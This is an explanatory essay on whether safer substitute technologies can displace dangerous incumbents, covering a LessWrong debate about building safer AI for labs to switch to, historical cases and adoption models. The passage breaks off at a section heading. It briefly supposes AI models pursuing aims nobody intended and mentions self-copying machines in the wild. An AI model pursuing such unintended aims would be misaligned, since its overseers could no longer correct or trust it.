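# Can an attractive safer technology draw people away from a dangerous one?

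## The proposal and the dispute over it

A safer substitute is a technology that does much the same job as a riskier one while causing less of a particular harm. Solar panels generate electricity without the carbon dioxide that a coal plant emits, and newer refrigerants cool a room without damaging the ozone layer. Governments usually deal directly with the riskier technology already in use, called the incumbent, through bans, taxes or safety rules. Another approach is to leave the incumbent alone and work on the substitute, in the hope that users will come to prefer it and the harm will shrink as they switch. Some AI safety researchers, who try to prevent serious harm from AI systems, have proposed taking this approach by building a safer kind of AI that is attractive enough to displace the dangerous kind.

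A safer substitute's prospects in the market depend heavily on whom the dangerous product harms. The harm may fall on the person who buys or operates the product, as when a medicine makes the patient ill, or on people who had no part in the purchase, in which case economists call it an externality. A buyer who knows about a danger to herself will weigh it against the price, but she has no such reason to weigh a danger to strangers unless conscience, a law or a tax gives her one. Many products do both kinds of harm. A car crash, for example, can injure the driver and a pedestrian.

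### A safer AI for laboratories to switch to

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the AI version of the idea in April 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the field argues in public. He had been listening to Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview with Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo about *AI 2027*, their month-by-month scenario of AI progress. The exchange began between 3 April, when the episode came out according to Metacast's *2027 Intelligence Explosion* (2025), and 9 April, when Vladimir_Nesov expanded a comment from the thread into *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025).

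Demski argues that having a safer technology ready would make it easier to act on warning signs. Suppose a frontier laboratory, one of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, sees signs that its models are pursuing aims nobody intended. If it knows only one way to build powerful AI, taking those signs seriously means slowing down or stopping. If a safer technology is ready, it can switch instead. Demski did not predict that laboratories would drop their current methods as soon as something safer appeared.

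He saw several routes to the substitute, including making small changes to present-day generative AI, scaling up infra-Bayesianism (a mathematical theory of how to learn and decide when no available model captures the whole world), and inventing a new theory from scratch. In practice, he wanted researchers to take the existing demonstrations of unsafe behaviour and build a counter-demonstration that does better on several of the same measures, without gaming them.

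Demski's second priority was to make AI less of an agent, meaning a system that pursues goals over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or using websites. He wanted developers to stop rewarding models directly for the results of long chains of activity, and to move away from the chatbot, which presents the AI as a separate person. In his comparison, a robot arm that spoon-feeds a disabled person from across the table is dehumanizing, while the same arm worn as a prosthesis is the opposite. For himself, he wanted a kind of super-autocomplete that would get his own thoughts onto the page faster.

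Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, doubted that anyone could make such a substitute competitive enough. He thought it very hard to steer the field towards something both quite different and safer, though he did not assume that the most powerful systems would come from simply extrapolating current methods. He had other hopes that looked more achievable.

One commenter also worried about time, estimating at least an 80 percent chance that systems built on large language models would reach human-level general intelligence within about five years, which would leave a rival design almost no time to catch up. Vladimir_Nesov argued that slow research in general can be handed unfinished to future AI systems, which may complete it quickly. Someone in the thread replied that this helps less here, because a substitute has to be nearly ready when the laboratories face their decision, and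 a set of ideas that an AI could later elaborate falls short of that.

### The general form of the strategy

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel agreed with Greenblatt and described the pattern without reference to AI. A technology X causes a public harm Z. Individual actors benefit greatly from X, so they keep using it. The strategy is to develop, on purpose, a fundamentally different technology Y that fills the same role without Z but is slightly less competitive. He set it against three rivals, all of which take X as given:

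- mitigate the harms that X causes;
- apply existing safeguards against Z, or develop new ones;
- ban X or govern its use.

He suspected that people favour the substitute because it is the pleasant answer, and that they overestimate how much individuals, governments or humanity as a whole can steer technology. He also thought the hope could be harmful if it drew effort away from the duller options.

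"Slightly less competitive" carries most of the weight in this description, and it helps to pin it down. The competitiveness gap is how much worse or dearer the safer substitute is than the incumbent in the eyes of those who choose between them. It takes in price, performance, the trouble of switching and whatever harm to themselves the buyers expect. It leaves out harm to others. Write *G* for the gap, in money, and *D* for the harm to others that one switch would prevent. There are then three cases:

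- If *G* is zero or less, buyers switch for their own reasons.
- If *G* lies between zero and *D*, the switch would benefit society as a whole, but buyers left to themselves will not make it.
- If *G* is greater than *D*, the switch costs more than it saves.

Suppose a cleaner van costs its owner 500 dollars a year more to run but does 2,000 dollars less damage to the neighbours. Switching would leave everyone together 1,500 dollars better off, even though the owner would lose 500. Gietelink Oldenziel's Y falls in this middle range. To get it adopted, somebody has to narrow the gap through research or subsidy, make the incumbent bear the cost of the harm, or require the change.

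He distinguished Y from a technology that wins on cost. Plastic billiard balls replaced ivory ones and so spared elephants, which he recalled was part of the reason for developing them. But they took over because they were far cheaper than ivory, and he would expect ordinary market forces to produce that result without any policy. In the terms above, *G* was negative. Such cases are weak evidence for the strategy because nobody had to persuade billiard halls to accept a worse ball.

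### Has it ever worked?

Gietelink Oldenziel then asked supporters to name a case where humanity deliberately and successfully steered towards a significantly less competitive technology because it was safer.

One commenter offered explosives and medicines as examples. Early chemists knew only one or two ways to make an explosive, and a desperate enough army would use an unstable one and accept that some of its soldiers would die. As chemistry advanced, armies could choose explosives that were both stable and effective. Medicines similarly improved from drugs worth taking only when near death to drugs with few side effects. The commenter conceded that individuals, not humanity as a whole, had made these choices. The examples also differ from the challenge in who is harmed. An unstable explosive mainly harms the troops who store it, and a bad drug mainly harms the patient who takes it, so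 buyers already had a reason to pay for safety. That reason is weak or missing when the harm falls on the public, as it did in the challenge.

The same commenter listed technologies that large parts of humanity have turned away from, including biological weapons, human cloning, asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. These involve harm to others, but in several cases people gave something up, often under a legal ban, which fits the third of the rival strategies. The commenter also thought AI differed from all of them because a bad enough failure would leave no chance to try again.

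Others in the thread pointed out that societies choose safer, less competitive products all the time, in the sense that almost everything people buy must meet safety standards that raise its price. Gietelink Oldenziel then narrowed the question to substitutes that work on a different design principle and that a society develops deliberately because the incumbent's harm is global and its benefit private. A compulsory airbag would not count, because it leaves the car's basic design unchanged. The regulation example still showed that the substitute need not attract laboratories on its own. A government could require the switch if it believed in the risk, expected the measure to help and had a workable substitute in time.

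That left solar power, which Gietelink Oldenziel himself called the best example. But by the figure he had found, solar supplied only about 2 percent of the world's energy, so it was promising but had not yet succeeded. He also doubted that subsidies had made much difference compared with the general advance of technology. Habryka, another forum member, replied that renewables had grown to something like 40 percent of energy production in the European Union. Gietelink Oldenziel objected that this figure covered only electricity in one region, whereas he had written about all energy worldwide. Both figures can be roughly right, but the European one is more relevant to whether a substitute can displace an established technology where a society pushes hard, and the global one to whether it has yet solved the worldwide problem.

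Market share cannot settle the doubt about subsidies. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, takes the opposite view of the history. He describes solar and other low-emission technologies as explicit substitutes, first for finite fuels and later for polluting ones, and he credits persistent effort through the years when they were too expensive to compete. Gietelink Oldenziel thought that deploying a technology that already competes, such as nuclear fission, or reducing the harm directly, as geoengineering would, had a far better record in general. That claim is hard to accept as it stands for climate change, since nobody has yet cooled the planet by geoengineering.

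His challenge is also awkward because when a deliberate effort succeeds in making Y cheaper than X, the result looks just like the case of plastic billiard balls, and a sceptic can attribute it to the market. A fair test requires measuring the cost gap when the effort began and estimating how much of its later fall the effort caused. A reply in the thread argued that this is easier to judge for AI, because developers know roughly what a training run of a given size costs. They would then need to raise the money, and a strong enough safety case might help them do so. This argument addresses the cost of building a rival system but does not show that the system would perform as well.

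### Differential technology development

The proposal belongs to an older family of ideas. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop, because no ban can be fully enforced in a world of many independent powers. He thought people could still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order, so he recommended differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, quotes the passage and finds it too dismissive of bans, arguing that locks on a house are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar.

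Later authors turned the slogan into a framework for policy. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposed it as one way to identify options for governing a risk, which should then go through a broader review. The published version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2024), changed the name but kept the central example, low-emission energy. According to the paper, the framework depends on being able to anticipate what a technology will do and to alter its timing relative to others, and both are sometimes possible.

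Both versions list three kinds of risk-reducing technology, and Sandberg explains the differences:

| Kind | What it does to the risky technology | Sandberg's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | Modifies it so that it does less harm | Carbon capture at a power plant; locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons |
| Defensive technology | Leaves it basically unchanged and protects against the harm | Seat belts, crumple zones and airbags in cars |
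| Substitute technology | Achieves the same ends with less risk | Clean energy; replacements for ozone-depleting substances |

Safety and defensive technologies are used alongside the incumbent, so a driver can buy a seat belt and keep the car. A substitute has to be bought instead of the incumbent, and it does little good if people buy both. The table therefore covers both Demski's proposal and the first two of Gietelink Oldenziel's alternatives. Someone can fully accept differential technology development and still think substitutes are the wrong thing to fund.

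Sandberg gives an argument for trying. Bans tend to fail, he finds, when people can develop a technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives to have it are strong and when many parties are involved. Building something helpful does not need everyone's consent, so a single willing funder can start the work even if all the others wrongly decline. This argument applies to developing the safer technology but not to displacing the dangerous one, which requires each of its users to decide to switch.

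Nielsen raises the more basic problem that informed people disagree about which technologies reduce risk. A missile shield may make a first strike more tempting, even though it looks defensive. In his own paper, Bostrom recommended getting superintelligence early, partly because it would help against the dangers of nanotechnology, but Nielsen suspects that few people would now say that work on superintelligence reduces risk. He accepts that the answer is often reasonably clear for technologies already in use, such as flame-retardant building materials. Comparing a substitute with the known technology it would replace, on one stated harm, is a narrower task than forecasting everything a new technology will do. A new design for advanced AI would still require much of that forecasting.

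### What the strategy needs

For a safer substitute to reduce a harm by drawing people away from the incumbent, five conditions have to hold.

1. **Buyers choose it.** The competitiveness gap has to close in the eyes of the people who decide, and they may care little about the harm that the substitute prevents.

2. **It replaces the incumbent.** Displacement is the fall in use of the incumbent that the substitute causes. If the whole market grows, the substitute can sell well while use of the incumbent stays where it was.

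3. **It gets past an entrenched rival.** An early technology can attract the investment, set the standards and shape the regulations, and so stay dominant even when a rival would be better for all. This is lock-in. Overcoming it may take years of deliberate spending, of the kind whose effect Gietelink Oldenziel doubts.

4. **It is safer in use.** People may use a product that they believe to be safe more heavily or less carefully, or they may alter it. A commenter in the LessWrong thread thought that general-purpose AI tools were already too easy to convert into agents.

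5. **Someone deals with those who do not switch.** How much this matters depends on the harm. Bostrom noted that imperfect regulation may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, where a few remaining users do limited damage. With machines that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach could be fatal, and a substitute that won over 99 users in 100 would not be enough.

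## What makes buyers choose the safer product

A buyer's choice between a safer substitute and the incumbent depends on four quantities, each with a rough value in money:

- *U*, the extra usefulness of the substitute, which is negative if it works less well;
- *P*, its extra price;
- *S*, the cost of switching, such as fitting the new product or learning to use it;
- *H*, the harm that the buyer expects to avoid personally.

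She buys the safer product if

*U* − *P* − *S* + *H* > 0.

The left-hand side is the competitiveness gap *G* with its sign reversed, so it leaves out harm to others. It includes harm to the buyer, *H*, only as she sees it. *H* is roughly how much she thinks the product lowers her chance of injury, multiplied by how bad the injury would be for her. If she has never heard of the danger, or thinks she is too careful to get hurt, *H* is zero even if the danger is real.

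Suppose 1,000 households in a valley heat their homes with wood. A cleaner stove costs 600 dollars more than an ordinary one, plus 150 dollars to fit. Over its life it saves the owner 300 dollars' worth of wood, and she expects 50 dollars' worth of better health from having less smoke indoors. Switching would leave her 400 dollars worse off (300 + 50 − 600 − 150), so she keeps the old stove. Over the same years, its smoke does 2,000 dollars of damage to the rest of the valley, or about 2 dollars per household. If everyone switched, each household would lose 400 dollars but avoid about 2,000 dollars of damage from other people's smoke, and the valley as a whole would gain about 1.6 million dollars. Nobody switches, though, because each household is 400 dollars better off keeping its old stove whatever its neighbours do.

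A leaflet about the neighbours' lungs would persuade only people willing to pay 400 dollars for the sake of others. White phosphorus matches mainly poisoned the factory workers who made them, and only a ban got rid of the matches. Most of the harm that worries AI safety researchers would also fall on people outside the laboratory that chooses the design, although a global disaster would harm its staff too.

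### Why prevention spreads slowly

Even when the danger is to the buyer herself, it often moves her less than one might expect. Researchers who study how new products and practices spread have a standard explanation, which starts from five attributes of an innovation as its potential users see it:

- relative advantage, or how much better it seems than what it replaces;
- compatibility with the users' values, habits and needs;
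- complexity, or how hard it is to understand and use;
- trialability, or whether people can try it on a small scale first;
- observability, or how easily other people can see the results.

Complexity slows the spread of an innovation, and the other four factors speed it up. The list comes from the communication scholar Everett Rogers. In *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, Rogers (2002) finds that innovations spread rather slowly when they require people to act now to avoid something unwanted later, partly because the reward is delayed.

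The reward is also hard to see, because it is an event that does not happen. Someone who installs a burglar alarm and is never burgled can't tell whether the alarm helped, and her neighbours see no result either. Nor can she test flood insurance on a small scale first. Preventive products therefore tend to do badly on observability and trialability, and buyers have to take their relative advantage on trust. *Diffusion of Innovations and HIV/AIDS* (Bertrand, 2004) applies the same attributes to measures against HIV. A smoker considering a safer cigarette faces a similar delay between the sacrifice and the benefit.

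Buyers usually underestimate *H*, but they see *P* and *S* clearly on the day of purchase. A safer substitute avoids this problem if it is also faster, cheaper or more pleasant to use, because buyers then benefit from *U* immediately.

### Two products that were safer and better

Riders of the high-wheeler bicycle in the 1870s sat above an enormous front wheel, and a stone in the road could pitch them over the handlebars. One maker dealt with the danger mainly through advertising. It promised that its Facile model, with a front wheel of 40 or 42 inches, offered "almost absolute safety" (Pinch and Bijker, 1984, *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*). Engineers at the time knew that the Facile's height and the rider's forward position still made it risky.

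The safety bicycle dealt with the high-wheeler's danger by changing the design. Rosen, summarizing Pinch and Bijker's history in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, writes that the bicycle took nineteen years to settle into a standard form with low wheels, a chain driving the rear wheel, a diamond-shaped frame and air-filled tyres. Women and elderly men had an obvious reason to want it because they saw the high-wheeler as dangerous, but sporting cyclists rode high-wheelers by choice and needed a different reason.

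The air tyre gave buyers a reason to choose the safer, low-wheeled bicycle over the high-wheeler, because it made the low-wheeler faster. Low-wheeled bicycles shook their riders, and Dunlop, the tyre's inventor, offered it as a cure for vibration. Most engineers thought it a monstrosity, the public laughed at its sausage shape, and sporting cyclists did not see vibration as a problem. Spectators laughed again when the tyre appeared on a racing bicycle, but the bicycle outpaced every rival on the track. Handicappers soon had to give high-wheel riders a considerable start against low-wheelers with air tyres, and before long no serious racer would compete on anything else.

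Pinch and Bijker call this redefining the problem. The sporting cyclists and the public accepted the tyre as a solution to the problem of going as fast as possible, without ever agreeing that vibration mattered. Racing also made up for the weakness Rogers identified in preventive products, because a crowd could see the benefit in one afternoon. Pinch and Bijker add that nothing forced people to judge bicycles by their speed on a track, which may be a poor guide to performance on ordinary roads. Luck helped the low-wheeled design, because its doubters happened to care about racing and it could win races.

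Dynamite had a similar advantage over nitroglycerine, a liquid explosive far more powerful than gunpowder but liable to go off when jolted. Alfred Nobel manufactured nitroglycerine, and an explosion at his Stockholm works in 1864 killed his younger brother Emil and several other people. In 1867 Nobel patented dynamite, which he made by soaking nitroglycerine into a porous earth called kieselguhr. About a quarter of the mixture was earth, which did not explode, so dynamite was weaker than the same weight of nitroglycerine.

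In return, blasters got a solid that they could carry, cut to length and push into a drilled hole, even one with cracks that would have let a liquid drain away. The change that made the explosive safer also made it easier to use. Restrictions on transporting nitroglycerine, which several governments imposed after fatal accidents, also helped by making it harder to buy.

In both cases *H* already favoured the substitute. But a large enough *U* would remove harm to others just as well, because a purchase can prevent harm even if the buyer doesn't care about it. The difficulty is finding a design that is both safer and better, and an inventor who starts from the safety problem has no guarantee that one exists.

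### Ford's 1956 safety package

Ford made safety the selling point of its 1956 cars. Every car had stronger door latches, a steering wheel built to collapse slowly in a crash, and a mirror backed with plastic to hold the glass if it broke. Buyers could add seat belts and crash padding for 25 dollars, or the padding alone for 16. In *Seat Belts*, a history written for the US Department of Transportation, Ronan (1979) reports that Ford expected the package to cut crash injuries by 35 to 50 percent. Ford raised its advertising budget by 30 percent, to about 21.8 million dollars, and set aside a third of that to promote safety.

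Chevrolet, General Motors' competing brand, had restyled its cars that year and advertised their power. It took an early sales lead, which began to widen in late December 1955. In late January, Ford's top management ordered its public relations staff to play down safety and promote performance and styling. The Henry Ford's museum note *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"* records that many people in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell".

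Ronan disputes that lesson. Ford's factory sales fell by 25.5 percent in 1956, but the whole industry's fell by 26.6 percent. Ford's share of new registrations rose slightly, from 27.6 to 28.4 percent, while GM's stayed at 50.8. Ford's share had been higher in 1954, at 30.9 percent, but Ronan attributes that to customers Chrysler lost that year. Some Ford officials believed the campaign had sold about 200,000 more cars than they would otherwise have expected, though that estimate depends heavily on how poor a year they had expected.

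Ford also compared the first-year sales of its optional safety features with those of earlier options, in a press release that Ronan quotes:

| Option on new Fords | First year | Share of buyers who ordered it |
|---|---|---|
| Crash padding | 1956 | 45% |
| Automatic transmission | 1951 | 25% |
| Seat belts | 1956 | about 14% |
| Tinted glass | 1952 | 6% |
| Power steering | 1953 | 4% |

Another count in Ronan's history gives 11.2 percent for the belts. Either way, demand surprised Ford. Robert McNamara, the vice-president behind the campaign, told Congress that the buckle makers were used to supplying about 50 a month and that Ford suddenly wanted 1,000 a day. The comparison somewhat overstates the appeal of the safety features, because padding cost 16 dollars, much less than an automatic transmission. Still, Ford's belts did far better than those of Nash, a smaller carmaker, which had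 installed them in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that only 1,000 had been used.

These figures are good evidence that safety did not drive customers away, but much weaker evidence that it attracted them. *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, from the car-history site Mac's Motor City Garage, agrees that Ford neither gained nor lost against Chevrolet, but concludes that most buyers ignored the safety message. About six in seven Ford buyers turned down the belts, even though the belts would have protected them and their passengers.

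Many people believed that being thrown clear of a crash was the best way to survive it, but researchers at Cornell University had found that ejection more than doubled the risk of significant injury. Others worried that a belt would trap them in a burning or sinking car. A buyer with these beliefs would estimate *H* at zero or below. The belts could also be uncomfortable and stain clothes. Consumers Union, a testing organization, tested 39 brands sold separately from cars, and two-thirds failed its minimum standards.

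A longer campaign might have corrected the mistaken beliefs, and Ronan thinks only a company of Ford's size could have afforded one. He repeats a claim by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader that GM executives pressed Ford to stop because talk of crashes was bad for everyone's business. Nader was a fierce critic of the industry, so his account needs caution, but the motive is plausible because advertising a safer car also reminds people that cars are dangerous, and GM, with half the market, had the most to lose from that.

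### General Motors' optional airbags

GM tested whether buyers would pay more for safety by offering airbags as an option on some of its larger cars from 1974 to 1976. The airbags cost about $225 at first and about $400 by the last year, according to *Out in Front* on the car-history site Ate Up With Motor. Jalopnik's *GM Introduced Airbags So You Wouldn't Have To Use A Shoulder Belt* reports that GM expected to sell 100,000 cars with them. Smith (1977), in *Air Bag Update*, put the number on the road at about 11,000, including Chevrolets that GM had supplied to fleets for a field trial.

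GM blamed low demand and the need to redesign the system. Ate Up With Motor notes that the company had hardly promoted the option, so the low demand was partly GM's own doing. The US road safety regulator later commissioned the consultants Booz, Allen and Hamilton to study the episode, using documents and interviews with dealers and consumers. The resulting report, *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System* (1983), concludes that anyone selling airbags would first have to calm the fears and doubts that let consumers dismiss them as poor value.

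A careful buyer might have expected an airbag to cost more than it saved, based on the regulator's own figures. NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984) estimates that mass-produced full front airbags would add 320 dollars to the price of a car and 44 dollars in fuel over its life. Lower insurance premiums would save the owner 76 to 158 dollars, leaving a net cost of 206 to 288 dollars. The calculation omits costs to society and the pain and suffering of crash victims, which make up most of *H*.

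NHTSA estimated that airbags in every car would prevent between 4,410 and 8,960 deaths a year. Its insurance figures imply a fleet of about 120 million cars, so airbags would save one life a year for every 14,000 to 27,000 cars. If a car lasts ten years, its airbags would remove a risk of death of between 1 in 1,400 and 1 in 2,700, along with a larger risk of serious injury. A buyer who saw those odds might well have paid $288 for airbags, but nobody could learn the odds from experience. By early 1977 GM's airbag cars had covered more than 400 million miles, which Smith still considered too few for statistically valid conclusions about their safety benefits.

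In 1991 Congress passed a law that effectively made airbags compulsory. Abeles, Burke and colleagues (2004), in *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change*, found that the cost of airbags then fell sharply as production grew, while car sales barely changed. They also found that the industry had tended to overestimate future costs, sometimes deliberately, by assuming small production runs. Mercedes and Chrysler, which introduced airbags early, gained a reputation that helped their marketing in general, and consumer demand for safety increased.

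GM's option was therefore a test of an expensive, unfamiliar product with little promotion. We can infer little from its failure about how a cheap, well-known airbag would have sold. The airbag's later success doesn't tell us either, because buyers could no longer refuse airbags once the law required them. That success does show that *P* and *H* can both move a long way in the substitute's favour after people start using it, but this helps only if something gets the first few million units sold.

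### SawStop and the makers of table saws

Buyers can choose only from what manufacturers offer. A table saw's spinning blade sticks up through a flat surface and cuts fingers as easily as wood. Around 1999 Stephen Gass, a physicist and patent lawyer, designed SawStop, which passes a small electrical signal through the blade. When skin touches the blade, the signal changes and a spring drives an aluminium brake into the teeth. The blade stops within a few thousandths of a second, usually leaving only a nick.

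Gass offered the design to the established saw makers in the early 2000s. They did not adopt it, so he and his partners began making saws themselves. The manufacturers had different incentives from the people who used their saws. They would have had to redesign their saws and pay a royalty, and they might reasonably have feared that selling one safer model would help people injured by their other models to sue. They did not have to pay for users' lost fingers unless a court ordered it.

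*Consumer group blasts FTC for 'undermining table saw safety standards'*, a Woodworking Network article, reports the group's estimate that table saws cause about 54,850 blade injuries a year in the United States, including 4,000 amputations. The group puts the cost to society at more than 4 billion dollars, or roughly 73,000 dollars per injury. These figures come from a campaigner, but even a much lower cost per injury would be many times the price of a small saw. Insurers bear some of the cost, and in a workshop the employer buys the saw while an employee runs the risk, so the buyer's calculation also leaves out part of the harm.

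Gass and others connected with SawStop petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US regulator for household goods, in April 2003 to require table saws to have systems that reduce or prevent blade injuries (CPSC, *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws*, 2023). CPSC took until 2011 to start a rulemaking. It proposed a rule in 2017 and a revised one in November 2023.

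Opponents made the serious objection that the rule might force every manufacturer to deal with SawStop, the company that had asked for it. SawStop had defended its patents vigorously, and in 2017 it won an order that barred Bosch from importing a competing saw with its own injury-prevention system. The patents that rewarded Gass for inventing a safer saw therefore also made it harder for other companies to sell one. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms within the government, complained in *Advocacy Comments on CPSC's Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024) that CPSC had left out some of the available information on licensing costs.

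The objection was somewhat weaker by then. According to Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*, some of the patents had expired, and in February 2024 SawStop agreed to share one remaining key patent if CPSC adopted the rule. Altendorf and Felder had also released sliding-table saws that prevent injuries in other ways, often using AI or sensors that detect an approaching hand. These saws show that SawStop's method is not the only one possible, but not that every maker of cheap saws could comply without a licence.

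CPSC announced in August 2025 that it would drop the table saw rule along with several others. Consumer advocates warned of more amputations, while Acting Chairman Peter Feldman called the decision a return to sound science and common sense, as ConsumerAffairs reported in *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws*. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, also opposed the rule in September. CPSC later defended the decision by arguing that the rule would have required a single patented technology and given its foreign owner an effective monopoly. A German company owned SawStop by then.

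The withdrawal took effect on 29 September 2025. Manufacturers may still add such systems, but CPSC (2025) stated that it would have to issue a new proposed rule to pursue a federal requirement again.

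## How a substitute gains share, and when use of the old product falls

The harm an old product does depends on how much people use it, not on its market share. Suppose a city has 95 diesel buses and 5 electric ones, and ten years later it has 120 diesel buses and 60 electric ones. The electric share has risen from 5 to 33 percent, which is a success for the maker of the electric buses, but the city has 25 more diesel buses on the road than before.

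Whether the diesel fleet shrinks depends on how fast the substitute gains share and how fast the whole market grows. It also depends on whether the substitute itself makes the market grow, which is much harder to find out.

### Why adoption follows an S-shaped curve

New products usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new users, so a graph of users over time looks like a stretched letter S. The marketing scholar Frank Bass offered a simple explanation in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). He assumed that the timing of a person's first purchase depends on how many people have already bought. Some buyers respond to outside influences such as advertising and news, while others imitate the people around them. In any year, the chance that someone who has not yet bought the product will buy it is

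*p* + *qF*

where *F* is the fraction of potential buyers who already have it, *p* is the strength of outside influence and *q* is the strength of imitation.

In a town of 1,000 households with *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 0.4, 20 households buy the product in the first year, when nobody owns one yet and only outside influence works. Once 400 households own one, each remaining household's chance of buying within a year is 18 percent (0.02 + 0.4 × 0.4), so 108 of the remaining 600 buy that year. Once 900 own one, the chance is 38 percent, but only 100 households are left, so sales drop to 38 a year. Sales peak just before half the town has bought. If *q* were smaller than *p*, sales would be highest at the beginning.

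Preventive products have a low *q* because neighbours see little to copy. Advertising can raise *p*, but without imitation, sellers have to persuade buyers more or less one at a time.

Bass tested the model on eleven consumer durables, and it predicted the size and timing of their sales peaks well. But it leaves out the old product, which matters most for the question of displacement. A household counts as an adopter from its first purchase, whether it throws the old product away or keeps using both. Many people who take up vaping, for example, also keep smoking. The new product could therefore reach all its potential adopters without any fall in use of the old one.

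### The Fisher-Pry model

Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, put the old and new products into the same model. They divided a market between two technologies that meet the same need. If *s* is the new technology's share, the old one has 1 − *s*, and the model is

ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = *b*(*t* − *t*₀)

where *t*₀ is the date at which each has half the market. The ratio *s* / (1 − *s*) compares the new share with the old. At a 10 percent share it is 1 to 9, and at 90 percent it is 9 to 1. Its logarithm rises in a straight line at the rate *b*, so a forecaster can plot a few years of data on logarithmic paper, lay a ruler along the points and read off the future. With *b* at 25 percent a year, the ratio grows by about 28 percent every year.

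The same equation gives the speed at which the share itself changes:

yearly gain in share = *bs*(1 − *s*)

The new technology's share, *s*, grows slowly near zero, because the technology has barely started to spread, and slowly again near 1, because there is little left to replace. It grows quickly in between, so the share follows another S-shaped curve over time.

Fisher and Pry fitted the line to 17 substitutions, most of them industrial. Peterka's *Macrodynamics of Technological Change* (1977) lists them with their takeover times, the number of years a new technology needs to go from 10 to 90 percent of the market. During a takeover the ratio grows 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9, so *b* is about 4.4 (the natural logarithm of 81) divided by the takeover time.

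| Substitution | Takeover time | Implied *b* per year |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic for natural rubber | 58 years | 8% |
| Water-based for oil-based house paint | 43 years | 10% |
| Plastic for hardwood floors in homes | 25 years | 18% |
| Synthetic for natural tyre fibres | 17.5 years | 25% |
| Basic oxygen furnaces for open-hearth steelmaking | 10.5 years | 42% |

During the Second World War, a large effort to support the switch to synthetic rubber pushed its share well off its straight-line trend, further than in any other case. A deliberate programme can therefore move a substitution off its trend, at least for a time.

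The fit impressed people who were used to economic data, but Fisher and Pry mostly studied substitutions that were already succeeding, so their results don't show how many new technologies reach 3 percent of a market and stop. One of the 17 substitutions was also still incomplete when the paper appeared in 1971. Fisher and Pry predicted that plastic would reach the halfway point in replacing metal in cars in 1981, but carmakers still build most car bodies out of metal.

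Early data are also a poor guide to how fast a substitution will happen. *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017), a study of transport policy, warns that a modeller needs data from beyond the curve's steepest point to determine its timescale, and by then a forecast is much less useful. Not all S-curves have the same shape. The Gompertz curve, described in the survey *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026), reaches its steepest point earlier than the Fisher-Pry curve and then takes longer to finish.

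To explain why the straight line appears, Peterka assumed that an established technology has to fund its own expansion, without a steady flow of outside money. How fast shares change then depends on the difference in production costs, how much investment each technology needs and how fast the whole market grows. A substitute that costs more to make than the incumbent would lose share unless someone kept subsidizing it. This is the same competitiveness gap as before, and a subsidy can change the sign of *b*.

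### The share at which the old product starts to decline

The Fisher-Pry model describes shares. Peterka stresses that it leaves out total production, which may depend on quite different influences. To work out how use of the old product changes, we also need the total. We derived the rule below from the Fisher-Pry equation rather than taking it from the literature.

Suppose the whole market grows at a rate *g* per year. Use of the old product is its market share multiplied by the size of the market.

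1. The growth rate of use of the old product is therefore *g* minus the rate at which its share shrinks.
2. Each year the old product loses *bs*(1 − *s*) of the market. As a fraction of the share it still has, 1 − *s*, that is *bs*.
3. So use of the old product grows at the rate *g* − *bs*.
4. It falls when *bs* is greater than *g*, which means when *s* > *g* / *b*.

With *g* at 2.8 percent and *b* at 25 percent, the threshold is 2.8 / 25, or about 11 percent. At that rate of growth, a market of 1,000 units grows by 28 units in a year. If the substitute has 5 percent of the market, it gains about 13 of those units and the incumbent gains the other 15. If the substitute has 20 percent, it gains about 46 units, more than the market's total growth, so the incumbent loses 18.

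The faster a substitute gains share, the smaller the share it needs before use of the old product starts to fall. In a market growing at 2.8 percent, the steel furnaces in the table would have needed a 7 percent share, while synthetic rubber would have needed 37 percent. In a market that isn't growing, use of the old product starts to fall with the substitute's first sale.

If the market grows faster than *b*, use of the old product never falls, even as its share shrinks towards zero. A market that doubles every year has a continuous growth rate of 69 percent, which is higher than *b* for every substitution in the table.

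World electricity is a good test of the rule. According to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), an annual survey by an energy think tank, solar power generated 2,778 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, 30 percent more than the year before. Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026) gives world demand as 31,779 TWh, up 2.8 percent. Solar therefore had about 8.7 percent of the market, and *b*, the growth rate of the ratio of solar's share to that of all other sources, was about 25 percent.

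Solar's share was 8.7 percent, below the 11 percent threshold. By the rule, all other generation combined should have grown by about 0.6 percent, and it grew by about 0.7 percent. If solar and total generation kept growing at the same rates, solar would cross the threshold a little over a year later.

Yet fossil generation had already stopped growing in 2025, because "everything except solar" also includes wind, nuclear and hydroelectric power, and wind in particular was growing too. Wind and solar together rose from about 15 to 17 percent of world electricity during the year, with a *b* of about 17 percent. Their joint threshold was therefore between 16 and 17 percent, and they passed it during 2025. This calculation takes *b* from the same year it describes, so it shows that the rule is consistent with the data but is not a forecast. Several substitutes for the same old product can together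 bring about its decline before any one of them could do so alone.

### When a new unit does not replace an old one

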